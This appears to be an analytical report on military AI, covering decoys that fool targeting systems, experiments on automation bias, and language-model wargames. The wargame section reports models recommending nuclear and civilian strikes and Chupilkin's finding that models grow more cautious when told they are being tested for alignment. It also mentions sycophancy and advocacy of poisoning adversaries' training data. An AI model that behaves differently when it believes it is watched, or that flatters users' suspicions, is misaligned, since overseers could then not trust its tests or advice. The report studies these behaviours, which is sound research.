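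Defense One also describes a Chinese night exercise in the Gobi Desert. The Blue side fired on what seemed to be the Red side's artillery, but many of the targets were decoy guns and imitation unit signatures that had fooled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. Blue's fire revealed where its own guns were, and it had lost more than half of its firing units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise.

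This example supports all three claims, since there was a deception, a system that accepted it and a decision to fire. But it happened in training, and the explanation came from the winning commander. Sensors and people were also involved, so it is unclear how much of the mistake came from the AI.

Chinese writers also worry about being deceived. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. Some of the articles warn that fake signals, maps and videos could mislead China's own systems. Others warn that AI may make errors so unlike human ones that users overlook them. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation, although the 2020 article shows that the idea was not new to Chinese military readers. They caution that journal articles may not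 reflect what military units do.

The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published at West Point, argues that the United States should secretly poison the data used to train adversaries' AI. It is not evidence that the government has adopted such a policy. The Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues more modestly for decoys that are merely good enough, on the grounds that even an advanced opponent has limited processing power.

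CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* recommends both investing in deception against Chinese surveillance and talking to China about decision support systems to reduce miscalculation. These aims can conflict. Decoys that hide which American launchers are real may protect the real ones, but in a crisis they could also make China's software report a build-up that is not happening. CSET also notes China's interest in feeding large amounts of public data into AI for strategic decisions, and says the United States must therefore rethink how it sends military signals.

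### How much the public record can support

| Case | Did someone deceive? | Did it fool an AI system? | Did it change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model F-16 at Kanatove | Yes | Unknown | A crew used a drone on it, but its beliefs are unknown |
| Striped trucks | Yes, or at least tried to | Plausible, but no public measurement | Unknown |
| Tyres on bombers | Yes, or at least tried to | It hinders many models, according to a US official | Unknown |
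| False ship positions | Yes, though ships may not always have been the target | Tracking services showed them, but the effect on military AI is unknown | Unclear, because ships also faced attack |
| Chinese artillery exercise | Yes, in training | Yes, according to Defense One | Yes, in training |

Photographs, wreckage and radio recordings can prove that a deception took place. To show that it fooled an AI system, an investigator would need the system's output from that moment and proof of what was really there. To show that it changed a decision, the investigator would also need to know what the commander believed and would have done without the deception. Armies usually keep such records secret.

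They also have reasons to hide their successes. If Russia learned that a pattern reliably defeated Ukrainian drones, publishing the result would show Ukraine's developers which images to collect. The side that has been fooled may not know it, and if it finds out, it will not want to reveal the weakness. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that his side keeps adapting to new Russian camouflage but would not discuss specifics. Tricks that have failed or stopped working are safer to discuss, so the public record probably understates how often deception works.

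Secrecy is not evidence that decoys often fool military AI, because outsiders would hear very little whether this happened every week or almost never.

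## Experiments on how people use machine advice

A wrong label, whatever caused it, leads to a miscalculation only if someone acts on it. Armed forces count on their staff to catch such errors. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them machine advice that is sometimes wrong and recording whether they follow it.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and it can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice, for example by striking a pipe truck that the software labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, the user does nothing because the machine gave no alert, for example by overlooking a real launcher that the software failed to mark.

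Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988. A later section examines this case.

A single decision rarely proves that someone trusts machine advice too much or too little. An officer who accepts a wrong label from software may have judged sensibly if the software is usually right and she had no time to check. Researchers therefore need to know how often the advice was right, and whether people could have noticed when it was wrong.

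### Why better software can hide its errors

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because someone who has seen hundreds of correct labels has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, and checking it will almost always waste time.

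Suppose software labels 1,000 objects and gets 100 wrong. The staff expect mistakes, look closely and catch 80 percent of them, so 20 wrong labels get through. A better version gets only 50 wrong, but the staff have come to trust it and catch only 40 percent, so 30 get through and the final results are worse. A larger improvement would still have helped, because if the new version got only 10 labels wrong, fewer errors would get through than the original 20 even if nobody checked.

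An opponent can exploit the loss of attention in either case. If it adds 50 decoys that fool the software, staff who catch 80 percent of errors will miss 10, while staff who catch 40 percent will miss 30.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had to judge by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail, and the researchers had partly or completely hidden some of these features.

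After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten test rounds. In most of these, they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right or wrong, but told participants that it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Combining these three variables produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

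Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and slightly more often when the aircraft was harder to identify. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest combined scores switched after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. The researchers relate this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If that explanation is right, a short introduction to AI could make staff rely on it more without helping them spot its mistakes.

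Switching answers after AI advice does not by itself show automation bias, because a person may switch from a wrong answer to a right one. In a further analysis of people who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches after AI advice were improvements among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most. The higher figure is based on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the index of AI background and the highest score was 0.86.

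### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer for themselves.

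Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0 percent), and cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9 percent). The totals of 1,592 and 516 include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI gives estimated rates of 18.2 percent for the public (95 percent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and 8.3 percent for the cadets (4.4 to 12.1). A simpler version of the model gives a gap of 10.5 percentage points, with a range of roughly 3 to 18 based on its standard error. Cadets therefore probably do follow wrong advice less often than the public, but how much less is uncertain.

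The cadets also responded more than the matched public to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. For the matched public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning that it matched an adviser's reliability more closely. But the description in this experiment was unrelated to how often the advice was right, although it is sensible to trust a well-tested system more. A supplier who exaggerated its test results might therefore mislead the cadets more than it would the public.

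By the paper's measure, cadets and the public had nearly identical rates of algorithm aversion, at 44.4 and 45.1 percent. This would mean the cadets were better at resisting wrong advice but no better at accepting correct advice. However, the aversion count may be too high. Kahn and colleagues describe it as covering advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But 702 people had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which gives about 1,560 rounds of AI advice in total, close to the 1,592 in the paper. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer, and keeping an answer in those rounds is not aversion. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

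It is unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI and had a practice score of 77 percent, against 52 percent for the public, but neither factor predicted who would follow wrong advice in the statistical model. Military training, the academy's selection of students or the timing of the surveys could explain the gap. The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before many people had used an AI chatbot. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

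### Random advice about enemies and civilians

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and then with 423 people online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants, who had been warned that mistakes could kill children, then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

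When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement 58.3 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from an initial 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent in the first experiment, and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. Because there were only two answers, the robot was wrong whenever it contradicted a correct judgement, so roughly 72 percent of its disagreements in the first experiment were mistaken.

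Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed with it became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though the robot's agreement was random and therefore not evidence that they were right. Staff could similarly become more confident in a wrong target without changing their answer. Counting only changed answers would miss this effect.

The robot's human appearance explains little of its influence. A life-size physical robot influenced people no more than one projected on a screen. In the second experiment, participants reversed 67.9 percent of judgements when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1 percent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. This makes the result more relevant to military software, which usually shows its advice as text and symbols.

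### Soldiers who resist machine advice

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). A reader commented under the post that the experiments compared AI with human analysts, and that the preference for humans shrank when participants could see the data behind a recommendation.

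The result is worth taking seriously because the participants were military personnel using a realistic display. It does not show how many wrong recommendations they would have caught, since someone can prefer human analysts and still accept a machine's mistakes. The researchers found that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, but according to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

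People may be more sceptical when the machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some were willing to use a robot for information but not for advice. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and found that people do not always give weight to a decision support system's output.

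For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, mostly senior officers with decades of service. Each rated nine hypothetical uses of AI in a large war. The survey randomly varied features such as the AI's precision and purpose, the degree of human control and the number of civilian deaths.

On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise AI (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 0.73) and 0.59 for the least precise (0.56 to 0.63). They also trusted AI more if it was not fully autonomous, if international rules governed it, and if it was used for collecting intelligence rather than for strikes. Their caution about strikes may be falsely reassuring, because they could still accept an error from intelligence collection, the first stage of the kill chain.

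These are statements about trust, and officers may act differently. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that officers can approve AI they do not trust. An officer who reports low trust in an AI system might therefore still accept a bad recommendation from it.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Main result |
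|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | In the easier rounds | Changed 23% of answers after human or AI advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 similar members of the public | Yes, in the rounds analysed | Followed about 8% (cadets) and 18% (public) of wrong AI advice |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 people in two experiments | No, they relied on memory | Reversed 58% and 67% of judgements when the robot disagreed |
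| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Partly, when they saw the data behind it | Resisted AI advice, especially when civilians were at risk |
| Lushenko | Senior US officers | They received no advice | Said they trusted more precise AI more |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the groups because they measure different things. The reversal rates cover only trials in which the robot disagreed, while the figures for the cadets and the public probably include rounds in which the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer.

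The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the difference in results between the aircraft and drone experiments. In the easy aircraft rounds, participants could compare the visible features with a guide. In the drone task, the symbol had disappeared and they had only a faint memory of it. In the first drone experiment, participants who reversed their judgement had initially been about 49 percent confident on average, compared with 66 percent for those who kept theirs. Deferring to an adviser can be reasonable when one's own memory is poor, provided that the adviser is reliable.

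The participants in the drone experiments couldn't find out that their adviser was unreliable, because nobody told them which answers were right. Feedback would soon have shown them. An adviser that is right 90 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of giving at least 10 correct answers in 12 trials, while one that guesses has only a 2 percent chance. Two good systems are much harder to tell apart. If one makes 1 error in 100 and another makes 2, a user could see hundreds of results without knowing which was better. Military users may never learn whether many of the labels they accepted were right.

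People seem to be most careful about a machine's advice when following it could lead them to kill civilians. Participants in the drone experiments were less willing to reverse a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy", and the Israeli personnel were most averse to AI when a strike would do the most collateral damage. This caution may prevent some wrong strikes, but it would not help staff notice that the software had mislabelled a real launcher as a lorry.

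Finally, soldiers may behave differently from civilians. The cadet study offers some support for this, because both groups did the same task. The Israeli and drone experiments differed in participants, tasks and displays, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Holbrook and colleagues suggest repeating their work with military, police or emergency medical staff, using more realistic decisions.

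### Asking for evidence to support a suspicion

Software can also mislead a user by doing exactly what she asks. Andrew Moore, the first AI adviser to US Central Command, which relies heavily on Maven, gave an example in an interview in autumn 2026. An officer suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks that a black pickup parked nearby is connected with military activity. She asks an AI system to find evidence for this idea instead of testing it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that seem to support her idea, but the house may still be the wrong target.

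This account comes second-hand from the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state-linked outlet with a motive to criticise the US military. Moore was also describing a scenario, not a known strike. However, the reasoning does not depend on the source. As the outlet points out, many of the 15,000 items could come from one original report or repeat the same data.

Even accurate and independent evidence can mislead if the search leaves out whatever does not fit. Suppose the house has a 10 percent chance of being a command post, and there are 20 independent reports about it. Each report has a 60 percent chance of describing something suspicious if the house is a command post, and a 40 percent chance if it is an ordinary house. Each suspicious report therefore multiplies the odds that it is a command post by 1.5, and each unsuspicious one divides them by 1.5.

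In this case 8 reports are suspicious and 12 are not, so the full set lowers the chance of a command post to about 2 percent. If the system returns only the 8 suspicious reports, all of them accurate, and the officer treats them as the whole record, she will put the chance at 74 percent.

This differs from ordinary automation bias because the officer already held the belief before she consulted the machine. It is closer to the habit Jervis described of fitting new information into existing beliefs. A human assistant could make the same selection, but might ask why the officer wanted it and would take far longer to find 15,000 items.

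Language models may add to the problem through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), based on an interview with Manson, lists sycophancy among the weaknesses that the US military knows about but cannot yet adequately fix. In the drone experiments, participants became more confident when the robot agreed with them, which is evidence for one part of this risk. But the robot agreed at random, so the experiments cannot show how often a language model would endorse an officer's mistaken suspicion.

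Researchers could test this by giving officers the same file on a house and randomly assigning half to ask for supporting evidence and half to ask for evidence on both sides. An officer could also run her search on similar houses nearby. If each search also returned about 15,000 items, the number would not be evidence about the first house. Moore wants people to be able to examine the chain of evidence and assess independent sources before they decide, according to the Young Journalists Club.

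### Volunteers, students and no enemy

Participants in these studies volunteered. At West Point, 236 of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course total. Cadets who ignored the invitation may also be less careful with machine advice. Wrong answers in these studies could not kill anyone. Real stakes might make people check the advice more carefully, or follow the machine to avoid bearing the blame alone.

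Results from cadets may also not hold for commanders, and Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers. They add that a military's procedures could require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Training individuals to resist automation bias would not solve that problem, because they would be following orders.

Participants in these experiments made only 10 or 12 identifications, while someone working through Maven's detections may face hundreds. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) distinguishes between how decision support systems affect people's responses to a recommendation and how they increase the number of targets and the speed of attacks. The experiments address only people's responses. If staff wrongly approve 2 percent of recommendations, they will make 2 mistakes in 100 decisions and 20 in 1,000, even if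 they are just as careful with the larger number.

These experiments also did not include anyone trying to deceive the participants as an enemy would. In the aircraft and drone tasks, wrong advice came at random, but an opponent can choose when and where to cause errors. Suppose staff can check the advice in nine cases out of ten, and that they follow wrong advice 10 percent of the time when they can check it and 60 percent when they cannot. They will follow 15 percent of the wrong advice if errors are spread evenly across cases, but 60 percent if an opponent places its decoys only where staff cannot check.

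## Simulated crises with language models

The participants in those experiments mostly judged pictures and targets. A commander might also ask a language model how a rival government will respond to a blockade, or which reply to a border incident carries the least risk. Researchers can't create a real crisis to check the answers, so they have language models play through simulated ones.

In a typical study, a program gives a language model a description of a country, its aims and the situation, along with a menu of actions that ranges from peace talks to nuclear attack. The model picks from the menu and usually writes out its reasons. The program then passes the results to the models playing the other countries, and the next turn begins. Researchers score each action by how much it escalates the conflict so that they can compare games. Other studies leave out the opponents and ask for a single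 recommendation or rating. Researchers can repeat such a question thousands of times, but they cannot use it to observe two sides provoking each other.

### The 2024 games

Later simulations followed the design of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its method. Eight invented countries, all played by the same model, chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. Each simulation started from either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Rivera's team tested five models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Meta's Llama 2) and ran each simulation ten times.

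Scores ranged from -2 for a de-escalating act, such as starting peace negotiations, to 60 for a nuclear act. A country that launched one nuclear strike and started peace negotiations 30 times would therefore score zero. An average score depends heavily on how the researchers weighted rare, extreme acts against common, mild ones.

All five models escalated at first from every starting point, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. They also tended to build up arms, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when a model would escalate. GPT-4-Base escalated the most and was the only model not trained with human feedback, a method that rewards a model for giving the kind of answers people prefer. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

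Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Most of the later studies lack a human comparison, and without one, a high escalation score does not show that a model is more aggressive than the officers it would advise.

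### Turning the escalation down

Elbaum and Panter replayed the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small public model with little training against harmful answers. They expected it to escalate quickly and so be a hard test for attempts to restrain it. They ran the game ten times for each change.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among likely continuations. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38 percent, and lowering it to 0.01 cut the score by 48 percent. Adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions also reduced the score. A short summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8 percent. Asking the model to write down how it would balance its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions reduced it by 28 percent, and asking it to think about de-escalation reduced it by 57 percent. With that last instruction,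 nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten runs to none.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their changes were easy to make and greatly reduced escalation, but the simulated countries still escalated under every setting. On the last day, the average escalation score was 11.1 without any changes and about 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether countries achieved their other aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored well.

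A low temperature also makes the model repeat its most likely answer, so if that answer is bad, the staff will get it nearly every time.

### Strikes on civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera's game to study which targets models choose. Six invented countries fought an air war over 14 turns, each choosing three actions per turn from a list of 30. Drinkall ran 30 games with each of three models, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

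Llama 3.1 ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in about two-thirds of its games, GPT-4o in a third and Google's Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. They averaged 3.5, 1.5 and 0.9 civilian strikes per game, respectively. These figures are rough because each model played only 30 games, and among the averages, only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant.

Drinkall also gave each civilian or "dual-use" target, such as a bridge or power station, an expected number of casualties based on three past attacks of the same kind. The figure was 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average expected casualties for the strikes that models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A single-answer test would not have shown this rise. The region made little difference, although Gemini struck dual-use targets 1.8 times as often in the Middle East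 as in the South China Sea.

The menu plainly named each target as a hospital or a refugee camp, and the game did not simulate uncertain information, so these strikes did not come from a mistaken belief about the target. A commander would be mistaken, however, if she assumed that the software would leave unlawful strikes out of the plans it drafts.

### Payne's nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match.

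Payne scored the menu's 30 options from -95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models received only verbal descriptions, not the scores. In 95 percent of games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes short of all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

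Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different stories, so he cannot fully separate the effects of time pressure and story.

Payne also included occasional accidents, in which the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one and told only that model. The action looked deliberate to the opponent, much as a mistaken strike by state A might look to state B. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose the third deliberately. A count of three nuclear wars would therefore overstate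 how often the models chose one, though the accidents also show how little room for error remains once a side has escalated that far.

### The same crisis in different words

If a model's answer reflects the facts of a crisis, it should stay the same when only the wording of the prompt changes. According to Jensen and colleagues, an earlier study by Shrivastava and others found that models' decisions in a simulated military crisis changed when researchers reworded the prompt or ran it again. Newer studies measure how large these changes can be.

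| Change | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same question asked five times, options shuffled | Eight | All five answers matched for 43% of escalation questions |
| Sentences added about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike | Eight | Nuclear threats or use changed by -1.3 to +8.3 percentage points |
| English prompt translated into Japanese | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Unnecessary nuclear launches fell from 40% to 0% |
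| Instruction to reason in English added to the English prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Unnecessary nuclear launches rose from 40% to 93% |
| One sentence added about being tested for human values | 20 | Average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100 |

The first two rows come from Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI, who wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the framing and the country making the decision, and collected about 380,000 answers. The sentences they added arguably change the crisis itself, since a threat to a state's survival is a relevant fact. The repeated questions are a cleaner test because only the order of the options changed.

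An agreement rate of 43 percent does not imply near-random behaviour, because a model that gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time would give it five times in a row only 44 percent of the time. If the answers to every question were that stable, at least four of the five would match for 84 percent of questions. The actual figure was 67 percent, so the answers to some questions must have been much less stable than the answers to others. For 24 percent of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and not in others.

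The translation results come from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against a country without nuclear weapons. In the version in the table, the nuclear-armed country was certain to win without launching. Touchent asked each model 30 times in each language. Several models launched less often in Japanese, but translation did not always reduce launches. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent of English runs, 13 percent of Japanese runs and every French and Portuguese run.

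Changing the language the model was told to reason in had an even larger effect. With the same English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. An allied headquarters whose staff work in two languages could therefore get opposite advice about the same crisis from the same facts.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) includes the newest models. It covers 20, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Chupilkin asked each model to rate its willingness to start a war, varying whether success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic costs were low or high. Half the time he added a sentence saying the model was being tested for alignment with human values. This sentence made every model less willing to go to war. It also changed which factor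 had the largest influence, from the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models to civilian deaths for 12 of them.

Models from the second half of 2026 are still sensitive to wording. Chupilkin's study cannot show whether they also escalate over many turns, because each model gave a single rating and no opponent replied. The average rating of 20.7 does not show this either, since it includes many wars with poor prospects that few leaders would want to start.

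The result also matters for how armed forces test such systems. If a supplier's trial is obviously a test, the model may appear more cautious than it will be in use.

### Do the games create the escalation?

Elbaum and Panter blame much of the reported escalation on using the models without careful instructions or settings. A sceptic could go further and argue that the games reward escalation. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and that a launch would win at once with no retaliation. In one of Payne's scenarios, a rising power learned that its opportunity might not come again and that it had to press its advantage. Half the actions Drinkall offered were strikes, which he acknowledges may have encouraged aggression.

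These features probably raised the totals, but they cannot explain why models behaved so differently under the same rules. In Touchent's English game where victory was already certain, GPT-5.2 launched every time and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack.

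In Drinkall's simulation, six countries each chose three actions in each of 14 turns, making 252 choices per game. Five of the 30 options were civilian targets, so random choice would produce about 42 civilian strikes per game. The models mostly avoided them. Even Llama averaged only 3.5 per game, or about 1 in 70 choices, though that was enough to put at least one civilian strike in most of its games.

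The number of turns could also explain a good part of the gap between Jensen and colleagues' results and Payne's. In Jensen and colleagues' single questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, while 95 percent of Payne's games included tactical nuclear use. A 15-turn game involves 30 choices, and if each carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include it. Payne's rules, his stories and the way each side reacted to the other would have to account for the rest.

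A language model can influence a military decision by drafting the options, even when a human makes it. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to use language models to draft operational plans and run automated wargames, initially for the US commands covering Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The sceptics' other objection, that no armed force lets a chatbot decide whether to go to war, is largely right about stated policy on nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control, and Payne writes that no one proposes giving language models nuclear decisions.

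Defenders of the studies argue that the unpredictability they reveal would carry over into advice. The evidence for unpredictability is strong, because answers varied between models, wordings and runs. The simulations did not test whether it would carry over into advice, because none of them put a commander between the model and the decision. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether a model's tendencies change what people decide.

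An officer might not notice the inconsistency. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An officer who asks once has an 80 percent chance of missing that recommendation, and may conclude that the model gives restrained advice. If she asks five times, she has a 67 percent chance of seeing it at least once. It is uncertain how she would then respond, because experiments on human reliance have had mixed results.

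### Using a model to forecast an opponent

Forecasting an opponent and giving advice are different tasks, and a change that makes a model better at one can make it worse at the other. Elbaum and Panter's de-escalation instruction might make a model a safer adviser. But if a staff used the same instruction while asking the model to play the enemy, the enemy would look more peaceful even though the real enemy had not changed. The staff could then miss preparations for an attack.

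A model playing another government also has no access to that government's private plans. It works from its training data and whatever the staff provide. When Jensen and colleagues put China in the deciding role, 25 percent of the answers they reviewed cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. That policy is relevant, but by Fearon's logic, declaring it publicly is weak evidence.

The choice of country had a larger effect than the added sentences. In otherwise identical situations, answers averaged across models included a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy, which their design cannot separate from bias. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary, an earlier study by Jensen and others found that models were most aggressive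 when they played the United States or Britain. The two studies used different models and menus, but an analyst who relied on only one would get a very different idea of which governments models tend to portray as dangerous than an analyst who relied on the other.

Comparisons with human players give little reason for confidence that language models can predict people's decisions in a crisis. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four training exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched 17 to 33 percent of the time. The students were not experts or foreign leaders, and two groups of students might also have disagreed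 with each other. Still, the match was weakest after the first round, when predicting a decision requires taking account of the other side's latest move.

The models' explanations could also mislead military staff. Solopova and colleagues found that the explanations mostly stressed cooperation, stability and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning, even though the models' chosen actions became more severe between rounds. A commander who read only the explanations might expect a milder opponent than the actions implied.

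In Payne's games, each model predicted its opponent's move before choosing its own. In games without deadlines, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a 1,000-point scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne considers the forecasts generally accurate, but some of the worst errors came just before a deadline. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide a real strategic strike, but forecast only a threat. GPT-5.2 then chose its final nuclear warning, which the program turned into all-out war.

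A forecaster can have a low average error and still fail like this. If it was exactly right for 19 turns and 850 points too low on the twentieth, its average error would be 42.5 points, half of Claude's, even though it was wrong on the only turn when the opponent changed course. Jervis described a similar problem in human leaders.

Running the same model again does not independently confirm its forecast, just as checking the same target database twice does not independently confirm a target. A low temperature setting, which reduces randomness in the output, would make the forecasts match whether or not they were right. Different models are somewhat more independent, but they may have learned from many of the same books and web pages.

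Military staff could still use these games to find moves they had not considered, since a move can be worth preparing for even if nobody knows how likely it is. To treat the output as a probability, they would need a record of the model's forecasts in real crises, made before the outcomes were known. Such crises are rare, and each new model would need its own record.

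## Military false alarms and misidentifications before modern AI

Military staffs have seen warnings of attacks that nobody had launched, and have relied on labels that wrongly marked harmless aircraft or buildings as targets. Six such cases occurred between 1979 and 2003, when the machines followed fixed rules. In three of them, officers recognised a false nuclear warning in time, while the other three ended in deaths.

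### Test data on the warning screens, 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian headquarters that watches for missile attacks, showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. The missiles came from a test scenario that had got into the live display. In *NORAD False Alarm*, William Odom (1979) forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was fake and began the procedures for a mass raid.

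They also had other evidence. Satellites that detect the heat of rocket motors were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles. Some sensors also sent data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, and officers there noticed the mismatch within a minute. Brown wrote that a conference of officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. No nuclear-armed aircraft took off.

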